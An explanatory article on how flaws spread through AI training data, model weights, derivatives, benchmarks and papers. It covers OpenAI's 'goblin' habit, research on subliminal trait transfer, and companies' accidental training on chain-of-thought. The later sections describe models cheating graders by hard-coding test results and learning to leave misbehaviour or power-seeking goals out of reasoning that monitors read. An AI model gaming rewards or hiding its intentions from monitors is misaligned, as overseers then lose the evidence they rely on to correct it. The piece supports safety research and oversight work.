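# Why an AI flaw has no single repair status: models, weights, fine-tunes, benchmarks and papers

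## How one flaw reaches many artifacts

People who build AI systems make datasets, trained models, adapted versions of those models, tests, test scores, and papers that report the scores. Each of these is an artifact, meaning a product of AI work that can carry a flaw. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) use the word for any persistent object that the software behind AI makes or handles, especially model weights. A flaw in one artifact can pass into others, whose owners may never hear of it, and people usually repair it in one place at a time. So when a company announces that it has fixed a problem in its AI, the problem may be gone from next month's model but remain in the copy on somebody's laptop.

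### From data to papers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of a general-purpose model into stages. Developers first collect text, images and other material, filter it, and have people label parts of it. In pre-training, they run a model through billions or trillions of examples, and a program adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, in response to its errors. Post-training then refines the model, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and partly through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely and others less likely. The reward may come from a program that checks a sum, or from human preferences, often through a reward model, which developers train on people's choices so that it can score answers in place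 of people.

Developers save a model's weights at points during training, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. They can train several models from one checkpoint. For example, the language model family Olmo 3 has two variants, one for following instructions and one for step-by-step reasoning. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the two share all of pre-training and one stage of fine-tuning before their training diverges. A bad example in the shared stages could affect both variants.

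A finished model usually reaches the public as a hosted model or as released weights. A hosted model stays on its maker's servers, where the maker can change or retire it. Released weights are files that others have downloaded and can keep, copy and alter. Somebody usually builds a system around either one, with filters, search and an interface. ChatGPT is such a system, and GPT-5 is a model inside it.

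Anyone who has a model's weights can also use them to make new models, called derivatives, by fine-tuning, merging or compression. Merging combines the weights of several models. Compression stores a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines. Most of this sharing happens on the website Hugging Face, which listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found 146 derivatives of one IBM language model there, in a tree five generations deep.

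A benchmark is a set of test questions with a way of marking the answers, either an answer key or another model acting as judge. Evaluation software puts the questions to a model, marks each answer and averages the marks. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a community collection of evaluation results, stores the outcome for each question separately from the summary scores of a run on one model. Researchers usually copy the summary scores into papers, rather than the individual outcomes, and buyers use those scores to choose models.

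### One bad batch

These artifacts are the nodes of a dependency graph, which has an edge from A to B if A influenced how B was made or how it works. In *Model Maps* (2026), Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues drew such graphs by hand for 15 model families and sorted the edges into 13 kinds, including training on data, filtering data with a model, and adapting one model's weights into another. They recorded 1,161 artifacts and 2,778 dependencies, with some ancestors nine steps away from the finished model. The graph for Olmo 3 alone has 681 nodes. The graphs for closed models are much smaller because the models' makers disclose less.

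Suppose a developer, Larch, pays contractors to compare pairs of answers to medical questions and mark the better one. In one batch of 2,000 pairs, all about converting drug doses between milligrams and micrograms, somebody swaps two columns, so the worse answer in each pair is marked as better. Larch trains a reward model on the batch. The reward model gives high scores to doses that are wrong by a factor of a thousand, and post-training makes such answers more likely. Larch turns the resulting checkpoint into a chat model, which it hosts, and a reasoning model, whose weights it releases. A hospital-software firm fine-tunes the reasoning model, and a hobbyist compresses the firm's version to run on a phone. A university group also obtains the batch and turns 300 of the pairs into a benchmark that treats the marked answer as correct. The group tests a dozen models and publishes a paper concluding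 that the more capable ones are worse at converting units.

The flaw has travelled along these paths:

- batch → reward model → checkpoint → hosted chat model
- batch → reward model → checkpoint → released reasoning weights → the firm's fine-tune → the hobbyist's compressed copy
- batch → benchmark → scores → paper

The flaw did not reach the paper through Larch's weights, so the paper would still be wrong even if Larch deleted every model it ever made.

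An edge between two artifacts means that a flaw could have passed from one to the other, but only a test can show whether it did. Two thousand flawed pairs among millions might have no visible effect. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes a real case of partial inheritance. A security scanner had flagged a text classifier for an unsafe file format, and some of the 24 models fine-tuned from it had the same format.

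Careful developers can also miss long chains of dependency. Olmo 3's developers avoided building directly on Meta's Llama models because of the Llama licence, but Hong and colleagues traced some of Olmo 3's training prompts back through two datasets to text that a Llama model had rewritten.

### Flaw, hazard, incident

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system for reporting problems with AI, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. A hazard is "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident", and an incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Flaw is the broadest of these terms because it requires neither malice nor harm.

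In the Larch case, the swapped labels are a flaw from the day the mistake is made. The fine-tuned model in a hospital's software is a hazard. If a nurse relies on a wrong figure and a patient suffers, that is an incident. If a pharmacist catches the figure in time, definitions differ on whether it is an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near harm, while the OECD and the EU's AI Act define an incident by harm that has occurred.

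The FLARE-AI definition is about the use of an AI system, so the university group's wrong answer key fits it awkwardly. The key misleads readers but harms no user of a product. To cover such cases, "flaw" has to mean a condition in data, training, evaluation or a model that leads to behaviour or conclusions its makers or users did not accept.

### What decides whether repair is possible

Once somebody notices the swapped columns, the options for each artifact depend on who holds the copies and on whether anyone can change the artifact in place, detect the flaw in it, or trace the artifacts derived from it.

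Larch holds the only copy of its chat model, so when it puts new weights on its servers, every user gets them. It can't do this for the reasoning model, whose weights it has released. Bengio and colleagues note that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while a developer who has released weights cannot recall them or make sure that people adopt an update. Hugging Face can take the files down, which stops casual downloaders but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

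Holding an artifact is different from being able to change it in place. Hong and colleagues distinguish static artifacts, which stay as they were at creation, from dynamic ones such as web pages and closed models. A hosted model changes when its provider puts different weights behind the same name, which makes repair easier but record-keeping harder. Cesarano and Monperrus note that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell on one benchmark from 84% to 51% in three months, and that customers had no public changelog and could not return to the earlier version. A downloaded weights file or a printed paper is static, so its maker can only issue something alongside it, such as a version 1.1 or an erratum.

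A pharmacist could spot the error by reading the pairs in the batch, but nobody can spot it by reading the weights. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish artifacts whose behaviour people can work out by inspection, such as scripts and configuration files, from trained artifacts, for which inspection is not enough. Testers therefore have to check a model's behaviour, and a clean result covers only what they thought to ask. Retraining without the batch and comparing the two sets of weights would not show whether the error is present either, because even two runs of the same procedure produce different weights.

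Detecting a flaw does not by itself lead to repair. Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face with public security warnings. Many of the warnings were for faults that a scanner can find in the file itself, which are easier to spot than a few wrong labels. Even so, 3,757 of the models appeared in the code of at least one public project, and the flagged models had 419 fine-tuned derivatives.

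Most repairs would stall at tracing which artifacts inherited the flaw. Larch knows its own products, but it learns of the hospital firm's fine-tune only if the firm names its source. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined the metadata of 1.92 million Hugging Face models in August 2025. The metadata listed a base model for 29.6% of them and training datasets for 7.1%. Some of the rest have no base model because they were trained from scratch, but all of them had training data. Links between datasets are even scarcer. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025), researchers could connect only 68 of 2,406 datasets to a parent or child. Because of these gaps, nobody could list every model that descended from the image dataset LAION-5B when investigators found child abuse images in it.

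A model's weights hold some evidence of its ancestry. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, compared samples of weights from different models and identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in their test. A model can also inherit the flaw through distillation, in which a developer trains it on another model's outputs. Their method cannot identify the parent in that case because no weights pass between the two models.

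### Source, artifact, effects

When Larch's engineers swap the columns back, they correct the source, but every model that learned from the old batch is unchanged. Correcting an artifact means changing it or making a new version. Here, the engineers must retrain the reward model, repeat post-training, and test the resulting checkpoint on dose conversions. Undoing the effects is a separate job, often for other people. The hospital firm would have to rebuild its fine-tune on the new weights, and the university group would have to re-mark its benchmark, rerun a dozen models and correct its paper. Some effects can't be undone, such as a dose that a patient has already taken.

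The flaw can return even if Larch does these jobs in the natural order, starting with the source. Suppose users have posted the chat model's answers on the web, and Larch collects them as training data for its next model. The wrong doses then come back, even though the labels are now right. Something similar has happened. According to Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4, cited by Hong and colleagues, the first version of that model repeated falsehoods from Claude 3 because the company had unintentionally collected Claude 3's outputs from the web.

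### A status for each flaw, artifact and date

Six statuses cover what people may know about one flaw in one artifact. The last column shows how Larch's case might stand on 1 June.

| Status | Meaning | On 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | The flaw never reached the artifact | An older Larch model, finished before the batch existed |
| Corrected | A named version of the artifact no longer has the flaw, on stated evidence | Version 1.1 of the batch, after two pharmacists checked all 2,000 pairs |
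| Mitigated | The flaw is still in the artifact, but something around it reduces its effect | The hosted chat model, behind a filter that recalculates doses |
| Withdrawn | The maker no longer supplies the artifact, though copies may remain in use | The reasoning weights, which Larch has removed from Hugging Face |
| Unrepaired | The flaw is in the artifact and nobody has acted on it | The benchmark, its scores and the paper |
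| Unknown | Nobody has good evidence either way | The firm's fine-tune and the hobbyist's compressed copy |

Two of these labels are easy to misuse. "Withdrawn" describes only what Larch supplies, so copies of the weights that other people hold remain unrepaired. "Unknown" leaves open whether a derivative is affected, but it is easy to misread as a mild form of "not affected" when nothing has been reported about that derivative.

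Repair status therefore belongs to a combination of flaw, artifact and date. It can be written as a function *s*(*f*, *a*, *t*), whose value is one of the six statuses. The flaw must be specified because the same model can be right about doses and still invent citations. The artifact must be a named version or copy because "Larch's AI" on 1 June covers several rows of the table. The date matters because Larch can remove its filter on 2 June, and because evidence goes out of date. *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) argues that every benchmark score should carry a period of validity and a statement of its scope, including the date. The schema in *Every Eval Ever* has separate fields for the date an evaluation ran and the date someone created the record, and a claim of repair should be judged by the first.

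Nobody can check the claim "the dosage flaw is fixed" unless it specifies an artifact and a date. Anyone who wants one verdict for all of Larch's products must first decide how to combine the separate verdicts.

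## Correcting the next model while earlier ones stay in use

Larch is invented, but OpenAI has described a real flaw that spread in much the same way. For months, its models had a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 29 April 2026) traces the habit to a reward and lists four repairs. The habit was rarely harmful, but the case is useful because OpenAI gave enough detail to work out which artifact each repair changed.

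### From a reward to a habit

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this very alarming at the time.

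Goblin mentions rose even more with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI sorted them by personality, a ChatGPT setting that changes the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation. The "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt described a playful and wise mentor, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

By those percentages, if 100,000 responses contain 300 mentions of goblins, the 2,500 Nerdy responses contain 200 of them, or 8 per hundred responses. The other 97,500 contain 100, or about 0.1 per hundred. Nerdy responses therefore average about 78 times as many mentions as the others. But if OpenAI removes the Nerdy setting, the remaining 100 mentions, a third of the total, will still be spread thinly across the other responses. Former Nerdy users will also get a few more from whichever personality they switch to.

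A prompt that asks for playfulness might lead a model to mention goblins even if nothing went wrong in training, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This percentage measures how widespread the preference was but not its strength.

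OpenAI had applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI took this as evidence that the habit had transferred from prompted to unprompted responses.

Training data offered a second route. During reinforcement learning a model produces many trial answers, called rollouts, and developers reuse some of them as examples for fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a loop:

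1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a goblin.
3. Goblins become more common in the rollouts.
4. Developers put some of those rollouts into the fine-tuning data.
5. The model that learns from them produces goblins even more readily.

OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI did not report comparing models trained with and without those examples, so it is unclear how much of the spread came through the data and how much happened during reinforcement learning.

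Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled version of the goblin case. They trained two small open models under a single system prompt on answers that always included the word "goblin", then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread almost everywhere. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and in 50.5% under the others. Training with more distinctive prompts confined the habit. With one called Playful Mentor, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than its average under the others.

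Going by that result, goblins should have appeared mostly under the Nerdy personality, which was also a playful mentor. A second experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests why they might have spread beyond it. They trained a model on goblins with no system prompt, then on another behaviour under a specific prompt. The second behaviour spread further to other prompts than it would have without the goblin training. For sycophancy, the gap between the training prompt and the others shrank from 20.7 points to 7.4. If recycled outputs had already put some goblins into ChatGPT's default style, the effects of later Nerdy training could have spread more widely too. This is a guess about OpenAI's models, which learned the habit from a reward rather than by imitating goblin-filled answers.

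### Four repairs to four different things

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March. It removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. Finally, it added an instruction to the prompt that Codex gives GPT-5.5.

| Repair | What OpenAI changed | Effect on GPT-5.4 | Effect on GPT-5.5 | Effect on later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retire Nerdy | A setting in ChatGPT | Fewer goblins in ChatGPT | None, as it never had the setting | None on their weights |
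| Remove the reward | The training procedure | None | Too late | Should reduce goblins |
| Filter creature words | The training data | None | Too late | Should reduce goblins |
| Add an instruction | Codex's prompt for GPT-5.5 | None | Fewer goblins, in Codex only | None |

OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, so the two repairs to training came too late for that model. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. The calculation that a third of the mentions would remain therefore holds only for the traffic OpenAI measured, and cannot be used to predict how often a new model trained on the old data would mention them.

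OpenAI employees noticed the problem as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and they responded with the instruction. On 28 April, before OpenAI had published its explanation, Willison (2026) quoted the instruction, which bans mention of goblins and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) suggests that OpenAI published the explanation because so many people were talking about the creatures.

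According to a report carried by Slashdot, the instructions for earlier models in the same file had no such ban. OpenAI dates the habit back to at least GPT-5.1, so the missing line shows only that OpenAI had not patched the earlier models in the same way. The report presented it as a sign of a new problem in the latest model.

Anyone can remove the patch. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction file is public. OpenAI also published a command that copies the GPT-5.5 instructions stored on the user's computer, deletes every line containing "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. The command doesn't change GPT-5.5's weights. In the terms of the first section, GPT-5.5 was mitigated inside Codex on 29 April, but not in a program that called the model without Codex's instructions.

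OpenAI could add an instruction in one edit, without waiting for a new model, and could remove it as easily if it caused trouble. But an instruction may only partly suppress behavior learned in training. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, which it then did every time. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced acceptance to 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none under the same prompt. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding problems with a grader it could cheat. The model then cheated in 54.7% of answers under an ordinary helpful prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. OpenAI has not said how many mentions of goblins its own ban prevents.

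Zhao and colleagues also tried a repair during training, adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers under the default prompt. In the coding experiment, this cut cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. In the goblin experiment, it lowered Llama's rate under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%. But because the penalty holds a model close to its starting point, it would do little for a model that already talked about goblins when training began. It also has to be applied during training, so it doesn't help people already using GPT-5.5.

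OpenAI has since released newer models, publishing the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. The April account has no goblin counts for any model after GPT-5.5. A later release date doesn't show that the flaw is gone, since GPT-5.5 also came out after OpenAI had retired Nerdy. Whether either newer model has been corrected is unknown until someone measures its rate of creature words without any suppressing instruction and compares it with the rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

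### Traits that pass through clean data

Filtering creature words out of the training data may not stop the next model from picking up the tendency to produce goblins. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's outputs picks up a trait that those outputs never mention. *Nature* published their paper in 2026.

In the experiment, researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example with a system prompt saying that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards any output that refers to the trait or isn't a properly formatted list. A "student" model, which starts as a copy of the same original model as the teacher, trains on the remaining lists. A control student trains on lists from a model without the owl prompt. Both students then answer neutral questions, such as which animal is their favourite.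 Cloud and colleagues also tested misaligned behaviour, and ran versions with computer code and written reasoning. In the number experiments, the filter removed between 23% and 38% of the outputs, and every student trained on 10,000 of the rest.

OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-4.1 fine-tuning used in the main subliminal learning experiments, so outsiders can't repeat them exactly. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría used downloadable models instead and confirmed the effect. It was very large for some traits. With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student mentioned Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 78% for the student of a teacher with a Trump prompt. Other traits did not transfer. Students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers became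 less likely to name those animals. Another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait.

A better filter might not help much. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish lists generated by a teacher with a trait from control lists, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find a signal in how often each number appears. Artificial lists that matched only the teacher's number frequencies passed on 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo models.

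Tang and colleagues also tested a closer equivalent of OpenAI's word filter. They trained the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next word, after deleting 43 spellings of animal names. Transfer of a preference for bears fell sharply, but some remained when teacher and student came from the same model. They could not rule out that other bear-related words had transmitted the rest.

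### How much a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed between models that shared a base or behaved very similarly, and mostly not between unrelated ones. They gave a mathematical reason. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training gives the teacher its trait by moving its weights a short way to lower some loss, a measure of error. The student, still at the starting weights, then takes one sufficiently small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any data. Cloud and colleagues proved that this step cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own loss. Imitating the numbers can therefore also move the student towards the teacher's preference for owls. The theorem covers only a single small step and does not establish how strong this effect will be.

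Experiments from October 2026 show that a shared start helps a great deal but is not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues varied how closely teacher and student were related and counted the runs in which a student's preference exceeded that of every control student. These are their results for Pythia models with 160 million weights:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
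|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer occurred even between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. The first row is closest to the situation of a developer who builds each new model on the same pre-trained checkpoint. A developer who pre-trains each model from scratch has much better protection, though a few students in the last row still gained a lot, one of them by 61.1 points.

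Researchers disagree about whether the effect depends on a particular training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a setting called rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues later produced transfer while training all the weights of Pythia-160M. Nief and colleagues had mainly used models with billions of weights, so both results may be right for their own settings. Still, training all the weights doesn't guarantee that no trait has passed.

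### When a test finds nothing

The wording of the system prompt also matters. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher with Qwen's default system prompt in place. At the best rank, 50.4% of answers mentioned wolves under that prompt, against 8.9% before training. Without the prompt, the figure was 12.9%. They conclude that the effect is fragile, which is reassuring about accidental transfer, but a test can miss a trait if its system prompt differs from the one users will have.

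Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed an owl preference through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned the first model to name the owl, then trained each later model from a fresh copy of the original on numbers that the previous model generated. Only the first model in each chain trained on any text about owls. It named the owl in every answer, the second model did so in 55.6% of answers, and the rate after ten rounds was 21.1%. The original, before any fine-tuning, never named the owl in 300 answers. These results come from three chains, two of which Vo and colleagues chose because most of the teacher's output survived filtering, so the figures do not describe an average teacher.

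When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the last models in the chains mentioned no owls in 180 answers. On all 20 test questions, however, these models' internal states still differed from the original model's in the same direction as those of the owl-trained teachers. The researchers then took the difference between a last-generation model's internal state and the original's, and added it to the original's. The original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, again without a system prompt. The trait was therefore still in the weights of models that had stopped mentioning owls.

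Testers can also miss a trait by looking for the wrong one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show traits related to the teacher's, and that testing only for the teacher's own trait can miss this. Similarly, OpenAI's search for goblins and gremlins also turned up raccoons and pigeons. A later model could stop mentioning goblins and still mention another animal too often.

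None of this explains why the goblins kept increasing. The owls became rarer in the chains of Vo and colleagues, and Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that traits usually hold steady or fade even when nobody filters them out. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism and repeatedly trained the original model on its successors' outputs. In one set of 270 runs, which used documents written by the models, the trait clearly grew in only 12. Traits grew reliably only under continual preference training, in which each round starts from the previous round's weights and rewards the newest model's answers over the original's.

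If OpenAI's models behave similarly, reused outputs could have carried the goblins from one model to the next, but their growth probably needed a reward that kept favouring them. If so, removing the reward was the most important of the four repairs, because a filter alone would not have stopped the process that produced new goblins.

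## Training errors found after release

Anyone could look for goblins by counting them in ChatGPT's answers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a training error that is harder to look for, because it most likely makes a model leave certain things out of its written reasoning. These omissions weaken the evidence that developers use to judge whether the model behaves well, even though its answers can be as good as before. Both companies had released affected models before they knew how far the error had spread.

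### Why graders should not see the reasoning

A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes while it works on a task, before answering. It can include calculations, plans, and remarks such as "the tests check only three inputs, so I can hard-code the results". Developers use a second model, called a monitor, to read this text for signs of misbehaviour. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, describes a monitor that looked for cheating on coding tasks while OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time. The monitor did much better than one that could read only the model's actions and outputs.

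Monitoring a model's reasoning works best when training hasn't rewarded that reasoning for looking good. In reinforcement learning, the score from a grader (a program or a model) shapes the reasoning as well as the answer. Suppose a model attempts a coding task twice and hard-codes the results both times, but writes down its plan to cheat only in the first attempt. A grader given only the code scores both attempts the same, while one that is also given the reasoning might score the first 2 out of 10 and the second 8. Training then favours the second, so the model may learn to keep cheating and stop mentioning it.

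A grader that marks down untidy or alarming reasoning could have the same effect as one that checks for cheating. With either grader, a monitor would find fewer plans to cheat in the finished model's reasoning, which would also happen if the model had become honest.

Developers therefore try not to base rewards on a model's reasoning. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the model's abilities and safety tests. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to it clarifying that the company had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. But in several later models, the code that calculated the rewards did not implement this practice.

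### Anthropic's errors, and their changing size

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered to a small set of customers. A technical error gave the reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The affected episodes came from operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some of them, the code passed the reasoning to reward models. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

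Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The company thought it plausible that the model had become somewhat better at keeping secrets, or at reasoning about something without writing it down.

Opus 4.6 also had a smaller, separate error, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model had disclosed in February. The reward had depended on the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, which occurred disproportionately late in training. In all of them, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, a kind of request where a monitor would especially need the model to reason openly.

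In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research notes that Anthropic had earlier exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4 to oversight as well, apparently because the company had not decided whether it wanted to avoid doing so. Redwood estimates that staff could have noticed the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours of work, and that building a process to catch such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

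Redwood proposes reading exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are exposed, a sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). Another check is to change only the chain of thought in a saved episode, run the reward code again, and see whether the score changes. Developers could automate this second check and run it on far more episodes than anyone could read.

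In August, Anthropic revised its estimates to 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview and 0.2% for Opus 4.6, as quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic also named four more models, with 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The August figures cover exposed episodes that the company actually trained on, so a difference in counting may explain some of the fall from 8% to 5.1%.

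The record for Opus 4.6 changed twice in six months. In February the only figure was under 0.01%. In April Anthropic said that the larger error had also affected this model but gave no separate share, so readers could easily have assumed 8%. The August estimate of 0.2% is at least twenty times the first figure and a fortieth of 8%. At that rate, the error looks harder to catch than Redwood thought, because a random sample of 100 episodes has only an 18% chance of including an exposed one. The same check on Mythos Preview would almost certainly have found one, even if only 5.1% of its episodes were exposed.

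These estimates may change again. In the passage thezvi quotes, Anthropic admits that it had believed it had removed almost every source of exposure, then found more. According to an article carried by Webull, the company described the 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a lower bound and was introducing controls meant to bring exposure below 0.1%. The error Anthropic disclosed in February involved exposure below 0.1%, but Redwood thinks even that could plausibly have affected the model's behaviour, especially as it came near the end of training.

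### OpenAI's two models

In its criticism of Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this kind of pressure on its models' reasoning. OpenAI's models were quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave, and Redwood had heard that OpenAI staff were working hard to protect the reasoning. OpenAI later disclosed that some of its graders had also seen the reasoning of recent models. It had built a system to detect such training automatically and had applied it to past training runs.

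OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood was not sure whether the figure covered all of the model's reinforcement learning or only one portion of it.

OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had a substantial effect, citing two main kinds of evidence. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed on scores with graders that could not about as often as two graders without the reasoning agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. The monitorability score, which measures how useful a model's reasoning is to a monitor, also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training.

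For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also reran the training without the error and found that the error had not affected the monitorability score. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The rerun provides a control, which is needed because the score could stay the same if the grader made the reasoning less useful to a monitor while other parts of training made it more useful. OpenAI therefore has better evidence about Instant than about Thinking, even though the same kind of error affected both and Thinking is the model built to reason at length before it answers.

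A control can't make the measurement more sensitive, though. If the monitorability score doesn't register a particular change in the reasoning, it will be the same for both versions of Instant whether or not the change occurred. Two runs also differ by chance, which could explain a small difference between them.

### From "no measured effect" to "not affected"

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI, but described a harmful effect that both kinds of evidence could miss. Suppose that in 0.1% of the episodes with the affected grader, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it had a goal of gaining power, and that the grader lowered the model's score only in those episodes. During training, the model might learn not to mention the goal. The monitorability score would not change, because the rest of the model's reasoning would stay the same.

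Comparing graders would probably not reveal the problem either. Redwood thinks it plausible that two graders without access to the reasoning would disagree 3% of the time just because of their prompts. With that much disagreement already, even an extra 1% would be hard to see, and this example requires only 0.1%.

The episodes in question would make up 0.1% of 1.5% of the total, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's text gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is 1% of 1.5%.) Whether 15 in a million is too few to matter depends on the size of the training run. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, in which case the share would be 150 million tokens.

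The grader might also ignore the reasoning in 99% of cases but change its score by one point out of ten in the rest. To compare small effects like this, Redwood assumes that the total pressure on the reasoning is proportional to both the size of the effect on reward and the number of episodes. If the reasoning moves the reward by one ten-thousandth as much as the reward varies overall, training on a billion episodes would change the reasoning about as much as training on 100,000 episodes in which the reward depended only on the reasoning. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this rule but expects the companies' training teams to know much more about it.

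OpenAI knows how many episodes it used but treats the number as commercially sensitive. Instead of publishing it, OpenAI described experiments in which it deliberately let rewards depend on some property of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. Various amounts of this training did not change the properties it tested. All but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models had, so readers can make the most important comparison without knowing the exact number. Redwood found this compelling for the properties OpenAI had tested. But it may take much less training to change whether a model occasionally mentions a bad goal, and Redwood suggested that OpenAI run the same experiments on that property.

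Redwood also asked for a better measurement of the grader. OpenAI could score outputs with and without the reasoning, using several grader prompts for each, then divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the reward during training. Unlike a rate of agreement, this would show how much of the reward the reasoning accounted for.

Redwood's reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the error had caused about deploying the models. This is a personal judgement, but an example with invented numbers shows how it can be reasonable and still leave one risk unaddressed. Suppose a reader initially gives an 88% chance to no effect, 10% to a large effect and 2% to a rare omission of the kind described above. Suppose also that the tests would certainly detect a large effect but could never detect the omission. If the tests find nothing, they rule out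 the large effect, and the chance of the omission rises slightly, from 2% to 2.2%. The total chance of harm falls from 12% to 2.2%, a drop of about four fifths, even though the tests provide no evidence against the omission.

The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similar things. Even if it had, a monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, because the model would have learned to omit its goals but not its plans for particular tasks. But researchers would have lost evidence that the goals existed, and later models could inherit the problem if they were trained on this model's outputs.

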